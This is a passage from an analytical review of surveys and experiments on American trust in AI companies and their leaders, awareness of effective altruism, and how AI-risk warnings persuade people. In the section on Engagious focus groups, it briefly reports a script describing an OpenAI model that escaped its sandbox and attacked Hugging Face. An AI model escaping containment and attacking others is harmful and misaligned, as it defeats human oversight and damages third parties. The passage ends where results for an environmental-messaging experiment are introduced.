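Opinion of AI is also less settled than that comparison suggests. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October 2026, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Some of that change may be sampling error. Any real change is more likely due to news than to culture, since the way people in AI live can't have changed much in a month.

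The weak link with politics that Walter and colleagues found may not last, at least for the companies. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of the reputations of America's most visible companies, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points (Axios, 2026). John Gerzema, the head of The Harris Poll, said that "cultural fault lines" were forming over whether AI is a benefactor or a "broligarchy", a blend of "bro" and "oligarchy".

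Gerzema's remark is his interpretation, not something respondents said. President Trump's embrace of AI and several of its companies is a simpler, political explanation for the partisan split. Anthropic, which fell out with his administration over the use of its models for surveillance and weapons, had a partisan gap of one point and ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. The trend is not uniform either. In Gallup's series, Republicans remain the most trusting group, but their trust fell the most in the past year, from 41% to 35%.

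### What people say about the leaders

Laughlin's *The AI Trust Report* (2026), written for the polling company Morning Consult, comes closest to asking people what they have against the industry. On 6 May 2026, the company showed 32 statements about US AI companies to 1,048 adults, half of them favourable and half unfavourable. Only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders "are generally credible and trustworthy", the lowest figure for any favourable statement. Laughlin calls this a red flag.

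Only 28% agreed with the opposite statement, that the companies "are run by people who are not trustworthy", so at least 60% agreed with neither statement.

Distrust of the people in charge ranked 13th among the 16 complaints. The most common were that the products have spread misinformation (39%) and that they threaten jobs (38%). Complaints that the companies dismiss concerns about AI's risks (33%), misuse personal data (33%) or put profit before the public good (31%) also ranked above distrust of the leaders. Some of these complaints also involve the leaders' conduct, such as the decision to collect data, but they are about what the companies do rather than their leaders' manners.

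Polls that name individuals produce harsher results. The consultancy Veleonis and the pollster co/efficient surveyed 1,566 registered voters by text message and landline on 2–4 May 2026. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports that voters viewed all eight executives in the survey negatively overall. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had a net rating of −3, Dario Amodei of Anthropic −33, Sam Altman of OpenAI −51 and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta −66. Veleonis advises companies on public opinion and so benefits when they worry about it, but the sample was large and the questions covered companies as well as people.

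Younger adults gave similar answers in a poll by CNBC and the firm Generation Lab, which news sites covered in August 2026. The poll surveyed 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, according to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*. It asked about nine executives, and Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, gives the question as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" The table combines distrust figures from TechRadar and Wilkins with trust figures from TechSpot.

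| Executive | Company | Trust (%) | Don't trust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35 | 65 |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31 | 69 |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, which owns xAI | 30 | 70 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29 | 71 |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | 26–29 | about 70 |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | 26 | 75 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24 | 75 |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | 21 | 79 |
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 19 | 81 |

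Palantir sells data-analysis software to the Pentagon and to US immigration authorities, so its position at the bottom may reflect opinions about war and deportation as much as about AI.

### What "don't know" hides

In the CNBC poll, the two percentages for each executive add up to 100, to within a point. Either respondents couldn't answer "don't know" or the published figures left those answers out. This matters because many young adults have probably never heard of Karp or Amodei, and if people have to say whether they trust a stranger, they tend to be cautious and choose "don't trust".

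Morning Consult tracks trust in companies by asking whether people trust each brand to do the right thing "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all", with "don't know / no opinion" as a fifth option. In March and April 2026, 44% of adults had no opinion of OpenAI, 73% had none of Anthropic and 80% had none of xAI. More adults trusted Anthropic (17%) than distrusted it (9%).

Those numbers could produce a result very like Amodei's. Suppose that 17 people in every 100 trust him, 9 distrust him and 73 have no view (rounding loses one). If a pollster makes everyone choose, and 7 of the 73 pick "trust" and 66 pick "don't trust", the totals are 24% and 75%, the same as in the CNBC poll. The example applies opinions of a company to its leader and compares all adults with young adults, who trust AI brands less, so it doesn't show that this is what happened. But it does show that a poll could find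 75% distrust even if most people who know anything about him view him favourably.

The order of the names also changes between polls. Altman did better than Amodei among CNBC's young respondents but much worse among Veleonis's voters. If many voters had no opinion of Amodei, his net rating would have been closer to zero, whereas a forced choice would have turned their unfamiliarity into distrust. The polls also covered different age groups and asked different questions, so other explanations are possible.

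Anthropic's high place in the Axios Harris ranking makes more sense given that a company most people don't know can still have a good reputation among those who do. Laughlin draws a similar conclusion about the brands in general, calling these "not hardened opinions". The missing opinions seriously limit the claim about social culture. Anthropic has closer ties to the AI safety community than any other large AI company, but the three-quarters of Americans with no view of it can hardly be reacting to effective altruism or to life in Berkeley. They may still have a negative image of technology billionaires in general, even if they have never heard of Amodei.

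### Opinion outside the United States

Morning Consult also asks people in 28 countries whether they trust ChatGPT, and the answers vary widely. Net trust, the share who trust it minus the share who don't, was 80 points in Nigeria, 72.5 in India and 55.5 in Brazil. It was 21 in Japan, 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. It averaged 9.7 across the English-speaking countries of the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, about 30 points below the average elsewhere.

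Between April 2025 and April 2026, trust in ChatGPT fell in the United States, Canada and Australia and rose in Britain and the other countries for which Laughlin gives the change. Both use and trust have grown fast in Japan.

These figures concern a product, so they are an indirect guide to what people think of its makers. Still, OpenAI has the same leaders and internal culture in every country. If objections to that culture explained the pattern, Canadians would have to know or care far more about it than Brazilians do. They might, since Altman gives most of his interviews in English and Canadians see a lot of American news. But differences in jobs, wages, education and what people expect from technology could also explain the pattern, and Morning Consult's figures can't separate these explanations.

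### From distrust to culture

People who cite these polls as evidence against the culture of AI usually supply their own explanation for the distrust. TechRadar says that the causes of young people's distrust were "fairly clear", because 45% of the CNBC sample expected AI to harm their careers and 10% expected it to help. Wilkins, discussing the same poll, blames data privacy, the deliberate worsening of once-useful platforms and damage to democracy. Neither gives evidence that respondents gave these reasons for distrusting the nine executives. A better test of TechRadar's theory would compare levels of distrust between people who fear for their careers and people who don't.

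When Veleonis asked voters to describe how AI could help or harm them, 34% mentioned job loss and 32% misinformation. These worries about the technology are natural reasons to resent its makers, but the voters were not explaining their opinion of Zuckerberg.

Differences by age are consistent with the idea that fear for jobs is the main cause of distrust. Quinnipiac found that 81% of Gen Z, its youngest group, expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 70% of all adults. Morning Consult found that Gen Z trusted AI brands least, with a net score of 4.1, compared with 17.7 for millennials, the next generation up.

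*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports on a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 adults. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% to 55%, and the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share who were more concerned than excited fell from 56% to 47%, although slightly more of them expected job losses than before.

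Fear for one's own job can't be the only thing that affects trust in AI brands. Amodei's best-known forecast was about entry-level white-collar jobs, which mostly go to graduates. Yet Morning Consult found that graduates trust AI brands more than non-graduates do (17.9 against 8.3), and that households earning over $100,000 trust them most of all (23.7). Perhaps better-paid people gain more from using AI or worry less about money.

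Distrust of technology companies in general is another possible explanation. When Morning Consult asked whom people trust to use AI responsibly, AI companies had a net score of −14, slightly better than large technology companies (−18) and well ahead of social media platforms (−23) and the federal government (−28). In its tracking of about 3,200 brands, adjusted for how many people have heard of them, AI was the tenth most distrusted of 198 categories, with a score almost identical to that of social media. Tobacco was the most distrusted.

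*Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026), a Pew item from December, likewise reports that few Americans have confidence in technology company leaders to act in the public's best interests. Much of the public already had little trust in people in such positions, so AI's leaders did not have to be unusually strange to be distrusted.

Veleonis found that voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favourably, by an average margin of 20 points, but viewed Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI unfavourably, by 20 to 42 points. A cultural explanation doesn't easily account for Google, which employs one of the world's largest groups of AI researchers and whose AI chief signed the 2023 extinction statement. Its popularity probably comes from decades of useful search results. That goodwill doesn't carry over to AI. While 54% of voters chose Google as the company they trusted most for online search, only 10%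 chose it for developing AI responsibly.

Younger people may also trust most institutions less. *America, meet your alienated youth* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports on a Harvard poll that found deep distrust of institutions and widespread economic insecurity among young Americans. Laughlin notes that Gen Z rates consumer brands lower in general, though the gap is especially wide for AI. Brookings also reports worries specific to AI. For example, 61% of young adults believe it will make people worse at thinking creatively.

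Culture could account for some of what remains. The low score for shared values is the best evidence that it does, and Zuckerberg's rating suggests that people can dislike an individual far more than they dislike his industry. But none of these pollsters asked whether AI leaders seem odd, arrogant or out of touch, or whether respondents would think better of the technology if somebody else ran it. The finding that people distrust AI executives is therefore well supported, but attributing that distrust to the culture is a guess.

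### How the industry and its critics explain it

Executives and their critics have offered their own explanations, some of which can be checked against the polls. Huang blames "doomers". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, complained of "so many cynics", and Altman called the public's embrace of AI "surprisingly slow", according to Futurism.

Huang's explanation has some support. In Pew's polls, the share of all adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement. That was also the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, which gave millions of people their own reasons to form an opinion. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% since then.

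People's specific complaints are clearer evidence against Huang's view. Only 20% of Morning Consult's respondents agreed that AI companies' products carry a real risk of ending human civilisation, and this complaint tied for last among the 16. By comparison, 33% agreed that the companies play down legitimate concerns about risk. If the doomers had won the argument, the risk to civilisation would probably rank higher. Huang could reply that he means pessimism of every kind, including predictions of mass unemployment, but some of the loudest of those predictions came from executives such as Amodei.

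Amodei's own explanation, in a social media post in August 2026, was that AI faces "fundamentally a crisis of trust" whose causes "go back decades". Common Dreams reports that he doubted any publicity campaign could change the public's mind but thought that "actually curing cancer" might. Polls support his view that distrust extends well beyond AI, and that medicine is among the things people like best about it. In Morning Consult's survey, 30% credited AI companies with advancing medical and scientific research, the second most popular favourable statement.

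But an old distrust can't by itself explain a recent change. Morning Consult's average net trust in AI brands rose to about 12 points in October 2025 and had fallen to 8.5 by April 2026, and Gallup's figure for under-30s fell by a third in a year. Laughlin links the fall to layoffs that companies attributed to AI, reports of chatbots harming people's mental health, and deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings). Amodei's explanation is also rather lenient on the executives, since it leaves out anything that the AI companies have done.

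Russell Brandom, TechCrunch's AI editor, argued that the public had already learned from social media what to expect of technology executives. He was responding to a manifesto in which Zuckerberg dismissed the idea that AI would eliminate most jobs. Courts and regulators had recently ordered Meta to pay nearly $1 billion over harm to children and teenagers, and Brandom wrote that "the fact that Zuckerberg isn't worried makes me more worried."

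Others blame executives for sounding too worried. Blaze Media's *AI's PR is in the toilet*, a column on a conservative site, points out that Amodei has put the chance of AI going very badly at 25% and that Musk has spoken of a 20% chance of annihilation. The column argues that they seem to an ordinary voter to be playing Russian roulette with civilisation while asking for trust. Axios similarly names executives' own predictions of job disruption as a cause of Americans' apprehension. The timing is at least consistent with that. Quinnipiac found that the share of adults expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and Amodei made his white-collar forecast during that period. Companies were also announcing layoffs in those months, which may have persuaded people more than the forecast did.

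The ratings of individual executives offer a rough way to compare these complaints. Veleonis's voters put Amodei at −33 and Zuckerberg at −66, although Amodei has talked about catastrophe and lost jobs more than almost any other chief executive and Zuckerberg has talked about them much less. This suggests that alarming talk is not the main complaint. Zuckerberg's record at Facebook is the more obvious explanation for the difference, though some of it may come from how few voters know who Amodei is.

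## Polls on the people who warn about AI risk

Few Americans know enough about the AI safety community to like or dislike it. About 62% have heard of OpenAI, but only 1% or 2% can explain what effective altruism (EA) is, the movement that paid for much of the community's growth. The community's reputation can't directly put off people who have never heard of the community, so any harm it does is probably concentrated in the small circles that have.

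### How many people have heard of effective altruism

The best evidence comes from Pulse, a repeated survey of US adults by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, many of them connected with EA. About 5,600 people took part in its second wave, between February and April 2025. Rethink Priorities weighted the answers to match the US adult population in age, sex, income, race, education, region and party.

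People often say they have heard of things they haven't, so the researchers asked about EA in stages. Respondents first picked the terms they knew from a list that included an invented one, "Globally Neutral Advocacy". Anyone who picked EA and claimed at least a basic understanding of it then had to explain it briefly. The stringent standard required a clear reference to a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or to a person linked with the movement, even one known for a scandal. The permissive standard also accepted vaguer allusions. Definitions copied from the internet didn't count.

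Although 12% claimed to have heard of EA, only 1–2% met the permissive standard and less than 1% met the stringent one. 8% claimed to know the invented term. These levels had not reliably changed since the first wave in the summer of 2024.

| Name | Adults claiming to have heard of it (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 62 |
| Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of FTX | 20 |
| Sam Altman | 18 |
| FTX | 16 |
| Effective altruism | 12 |
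| "Globally Neutral Advocacy" (invented) | 8 |
| Longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority | 5 |
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | 4 |
| 80,000 Hours | about 1 |

Nick Bostrom and Will MacAskill, the philosopher who helped to found EA, had name recognition of 1–2%, about the same as a made-up person. The movement's disgraced donor is better known than its thinkers, and more people claim to have heard of him than of the movement.

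EA is only one part of the AI safety community, and people who have never heard of it may still have seen Geoffrey Hinton on television or have a mental picture of an "AI doomer". Pulse therefore understates how many people have some impression of risk advocates. It is a better guide to how many people know EA, a subculture whose own members worry about its habits. The 2025 figures can't reflect anything people have heard since that spring, though Rethink Priorities planned a third wave for later that year.

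### What people who know it think

Among people who knew of effective altruism (EA), 65–70% had at least a slightly positive opinion of it, depending on how strictly awareness was defined, and 20–28% had a negative one. These percentages are based on roughly 56 to 112 people, or 1–2% of the 5,600 respondents.

If 1% of American adults know what EA is and 20% of those dislike it, then 0.2% of all adults have an informed negative view of it. If 2% know it and 28% of those dislike it, the share is 0.56%. The range is therefore roughly two to six adults in every thousand.

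The first wave supports this estimate. Nine of its 4,890 respondents alluded to FTX when they explained EA. All nine had a negative opinion of EA, and they made up more than half of the respondents who did, so at most 17 people in the sample, or about 0.35%, had a negative opinion of it.

In 2025, people who had heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4 under the stringent standard, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. Under the permissive standard, the averages were 4.5 and 5.5. The gap does not necessarily mean that the scandal turned admirers into critics. A member of the Rethink Priorities team, replying to a reader, warned against assuming that people who now like EA would change their minds if they learned about FTX, because some of the critics may have heard of EA only through the scandal. The method also counts anyone who mentions a scandal as knowing the movement, which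 adds critics to that group.

Respondents who didn't know EA read a short description of its method and its main causes: global poverty, factory farming and long-term risks such as AI. Of these, 57% reacted positively, 36% were neutral and 7% reacted negatively. Democrats liked the description more than Republicans (67% compared with 50%). Positive reactions had fallen slightly since 2024, with the largest drops among Republicans, older people and those with less education.

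The text presents the movement favourably by describing its aims and leaving out its parties, its group houses and Bankman-Fried. Still, the result suggests that the ideas alone don't repel many people.

### Which names and causes sound strange

Much of the advice about weirdness points is based on guesses about what sounds odd to outsiders. Rethink Priorities has tested some of those guesses in three pilot studies, partly funded by Open Philanthropy.

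In one study, about 1,400 US adults rated causes worded either moderately or more controversially. The controversial versions were generally less popular, and the difference was large for factory farming and for "digital sentience", the possibility that AI systems are conscious and deserve protection. There was no apparent difference for pandemics, even though the controversial version mentioned "the destruction of humanity", perhaps because Covid-19 had made such talk familiar. Digital sentience was among the least popular causes in either version, although many people were neutral about it.

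Another 2,100 Americans saw names alone, descriptions alone, or both. People liked most names less than the descriptions, mainly because more people were neutral about a name alone. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well as a name and "existential security" did poorly. "Longtermism" did badly in every version, and people chose it most often as the item they liked least.

In the third study, about 1,200 British adults rated named and described ideas from 1 to 7. AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. The researchers estimated that 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism, where 50% would mean no preference. Participants compared every item side by side, which tends to sharpen differences, and the researchers asked readers not to rely heavily on the results before larger tests.

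The researchers also opened betting markets on six of the comparisons to see whether people could predict the results. Bettors favoured the wrong answer in four. They wrongly expected EA to be more popular than global catastrophic risk reduction, and effective giving to be more popular than AI safety. People who advise the AI safety community to hide its strangest-sounding work may therefore be wrong about what to hide. AI safety does not seem to need hiding, though longtermism might.

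### Whom people trust on AI safety

People can support a cause without trusting those who promote it. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, reports on a survey that asked 2,000 US adults whom they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. Hardin (2026) announced one of the institute's initiatives in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which demanded a ban on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and has public support. The announcement cited a new poll as evidence that it lacks that support.

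Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives more detailed results from the 2025 survey, which the consultancy carried out between 29 September and 5 October. University AI researchers were the most trusted, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. AI companies and their leaders scored much lower. The institute says that 69% would most trust AI researchers or international bodies, but that figure combines several answers and does not measure trust in any one group.

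This ranking is compatible with the poor ratings that AI scientists received in Walter and colleagues' study, since people can distrust every group on a list and still prefer one of them. The preference for universities also fits how the Amsterdam students rated scientists. Much of the AI safety community works in non-profits or inside the companies, so a warning might carry more weight with the public if it came from a professor. The survey can't confirm this because respondents rated types of employer, not warnings from them.

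One in five respondents would trust nobody on the list to guide them. The share was higher among people who had never used AI (35%), Republican women (31%) and conservatives (29%). It was also higher (30%) among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, a group that risk advocates might expect to be their natural audience.

### Why people reject the extinction statement

If the reputation of risk advocates were turning many people against their message, some of those people might say so when asked why they disagree. Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,101 Americans for *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* in 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its one-sentence statement on extinction, and asked them to explain their views. Lance Bush and David Moss categorized the answers of the 342 people who disagreed, and an answer could fall into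 more than one category.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed (%) |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0 |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6 |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8 |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8 |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0 |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9 |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6 |

Many of those who put other problems first objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics. Others named climate change. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43.3% versus 27.8%).

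None of the headings concerns the people who signed the statement. The closest thing to a complaint about them was under science fiction, where one respondent thought that "these people" watched too many films. Will Howard, a reader on the EA forum, was surprised that so few people gave science fiction as a reason, because fear of sounding like it had been a major consideration in how effective altruists talked about AI.

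The survey asked people to explain their response to the statement, not what they thought of its signatories, so respondents had little reason to mention the signatories. Moss acknowledged that people may also not know their real reasons and may invent respectable ones afterwards. Distrust of a speaker could lead people to believe the danger is exaggerated, an effect like the one Hovland and Weiss found. The sample came from an online panel and was not weighted to represent the country.

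In an earlier and more representative survey by Rethink Priorities, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The Pulse figures set a firmer limit on how much of that disagreement could come from informed critics of EA. They were only 0.56% of respondents, so even if all of them disagreed, they would make up only about 2% of the 26%. The rest must have had some other reason, which could still include a vaguer dislike of technology people.

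### "Nerdy white men"

In an August 2023 comment on *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a reader, Siebe Rozendal, suggested that the messengers might matter because people ask themselves whether "people like me" are concerned about AI. He wrote that "nerdy white men", himself included, did most of the risk communication, and that the messengers should be more diverse.

Moss thought the idea worth testing and said an experiment with different messengers would be fairly easy. But he pointed out, and Rozendal conceded, that the existing evidence was against it. If women were discounting the warning because men delivered it, they should be less worried than men, yet in his surveys women were more likely to support a pause in AI development, favour regulation and expect harm from AI.

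Later polls are consistent with Moss on women. In the 2025 wave of Pulse, Rethink Priorities found that women were more worried about AI than men and agreed more with statements about its risks. Bryson Gillette found that an immediate pause until AI is proven safe was among the three approaches women supported most, while men's top three were all forms of regulation. Women also liked the description of EA more than the population as a whole, though men were two to three times as likely to know the movement.

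These findings contradict the claim that male messengers have left women unconcerned. They can't show that the messengers have no effect, because women might be more cautious about AI for other reasons and might worry even more if they heard the warning from other women. The part of Rozendal's remark about race is harder to check, because the summary of Pulse's AI results names white adults as one of the more worried groups, while the detailed account names non-white adults.

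### Elite universities and officials

Public opinion is a poor guide to opinion in the places where the AI safety community recruits and lobbies. Rethink Priorities found that, among people who had been to university, those who had attended certain elite institutions, including Oxford, Cambridge and the 20 highest-ranked American universities, were significantly more likely to have heard of effective altruism. Awareness was also higher among men, richer people and those aged 25 to 45. Separate Rethink Priorities research on American campuses suggested that awareness at elite universities could average over 10%.

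If 10% of students at such a university know EA and 20–28% of those dislike it, as in the national sample, then 20 to 28 students in every thousand would have an informed negative view, roughly four to five times the highest national estimate. That may be enough to matter to a small field that hires from a few universities, especially if the critics include many of the students already interested in AI. But the national sample is a weak guide to what students think, and some of them will know the local EA group personally.

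Pulse also can't show what officials think. A survey of 5,600 adults will include too few members of Congress, legislative aides or civil servants to describe their views. These officials may know of risk advocates through meetings, donors or hostile colleagues, and one who thinks the advocates are cranks could do more damage to a bill than thousands of voters who have never heard of them. Officials and journalists can also pass their opinion on to the public, for instance by calling the advocates "doomers", and a voter who picks up the label that way would still fail Pulse's test of awareness.

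None of these polls measures whether students who dislike EA avoid jobs in AI safety, or whether officials who dislike it discount warnings they would accept from someone else. When a reader suggested surveying specific groups, such as people in technology and policy, Rethink Priorities agreed this would be valuable and offered to do it if someone paid.

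## Experiments on messages and messengers

Unlike polls, experiments can show whether people would have believed a warning if somebody else had given it, because researchers randomly assign the message each person reads and the name attached to it. A warning about extinction might fail because people find the idea implausible or because they dislike the person giving it. The claim that AI's social culture affects who is believed depends on the second explanation. But most experiments on AI risk have varied the message, and very few have varied the speaker.

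### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Critics of risk advocates often complain that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment, discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the complaint is correct, people who care about those harms have a reason to resent risk advocates however politely those advocates behave.

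In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Three groups each saw five news headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were all about catastrophe, another's about immediate harms, and the third's about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

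The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Answers on such scales typically have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of a little over one point, so the effect was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is modest for five alarming headlines in a row. On a ten-point version of the question, the rise was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

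The results for immediate harms were mixed. In the second experiment, people who saw the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That supports the critics, though the result narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the larger third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for that change, so a small distraction effect is still possible, but one as large as in the second experiment looks unlikely. People also still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

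The title of the paper is therefore a little stronger than its evidence. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The participants were paid survey-takers recruited through the website Prolific, and they answered soon after reading. The critics could also reply that they were worried about newspaper space and legislators' time, which are limited, while a person's capacity for worry may not be.

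AI people are also criticized for describing software as though it had a mind. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 people seven or eight pages of articles about AI. Readers of one version were told that nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and readers of the other that nobody fully understood "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no effect on opinions about job losses, loss of control, safety testing or AI's overall impact.

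Hou and colleagues had a further 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, to check that a single reading session could change anybody's mind. These readers' opinions changed substantially. The catastrophe articles differed from the others in subject, tone and publication, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Still, readers seem to respond more to what an article claims than to whether it talks about software as if it were a person.

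### Which warnings move people most

People may find an extinction warning somewhat persuasive but find other warnings more persuasive. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages and asking which was the most compelling and which the least.

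Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. It was worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth out of six. For jobs and children, plain statements of the danger did better than vivid stories or appeals to consensus.

Trippenbach and colleagues call existential-risk messaging "ineffective", but a ranking can't establish that. If all 18 messages had persuaded everybody, one theme would still have come last. The survey also didn't measure whether anyone signed a petition or changed their mind. People in the focus groups cared a lot about jobs but seldom saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, and the researchers argue for campaigning on everyday harms.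 They therefore have a stake in the result, although they also take existential risk seriously and might have preferred to find that talking about it worked.

Their explanation is that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers that have no parallel in their own lives. They admit that nobody has tested these ideas directly on AI risk. They also suggest that members of the AI safety community are unusual in their ability to think calmly about mortal danger. If so, risk advocates may wrongly assume that the arguments that recruited them will recruit other people. The community's culture would then affect who is persuaded through its choice of message, and people could be unmoved without disliking the advocates.

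The research firm Engagious came closer to testing the effect of the speaker, though partly by accident. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July, participants heard a script that said they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

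In the August script, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of an OpenAI model that escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says the dangers no longer seemed implausible.

The comparison does not establish that conservatives reject warnings from AI executives, because the August script also replaced an opinion with a real event, which is better evidence. Engagious also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. The summary gives no number of participants and describes no control group. Engagious was trying to find a persuasive case for safety rules, not to find out why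 an earlier case failed.

The industry's optimistic messages also did badly. Participants didn't believe a script that promised dramatic gains in health, food production and the economy, and they rejected the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. In the July round, participants supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. A campaign for such laws might therefore not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction, and the image of the people who warn about it would then matter less.

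### Before-and-after surveys

Campaigners often survey audiences before and after they hear the case for AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports one such survey, from a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for 35 minutes, partly using objections he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

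Kestin and Soares could match answers across both surveys for 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended. These respondents' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that overstates the change because people chose one of seven ranges and the median moved up by one range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

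Newcomers changed their estimates most. Among the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the group's average rose by 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

There was no control group, so the survey can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice in an evening or of having just listened to Soares, whose position was obvious. The answers were anonymous, which reduces but doesn't remove the pressure to agree with him. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unimpressed, the matched sample makes the talk look more persuasive than it was. Soares also co-wrote the paper.

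Kestin and Soares report that their data were 3,734 times more likely if upward changes were more common than downward ones than if both were equally common. This rules out chance fairly well. But social pressure or early departures would produce the same pattern, and the figure doesn't distinguish between them.

The audience was also unusual before Soares spoke. Its average estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, and 93% of the audience already agreed with the 2023 extinction statement. People who find MIRI's leaders off-putting, or who laughed at the book's title, probably did not attend. Still, the survey suggests that a prominent member of the AI safety community can persuade curious newcomers in person.

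Other tests varied the speaker and the text together. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, showed Americans and Dutch people various articles and videos, including one billed as Elon Musk's "last warning". *Paper Summary*, a forum post on the study, reports that awareness of the risk rose but support for military involvement in AI development didn't. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a test in which AI experts read different texts on safety (P(doom) is insiders' slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). They liked an excerpt by Stuart Russell best, though none of the texts clearly changed their opinions. Russell's excerpt may have done well because of his reputation or because it was better written.

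Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, reported the most striking figures but used the weakest method. After reading his material for an average of three minutes, 79% of participants in his pilot said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risk, and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Participants judged for themselves how much their views had changed, and anyone who had just read a campaigner's text could guess which answer he hoped for.

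### The same message from a scientist and a journalist

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied the message and the speaker separately. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Four groups read a short text that presented AI as either good or bad for the environment, credited to either a scientist or a news outlet. The fifth read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The group that read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5, and the other groups differed from it as follows.

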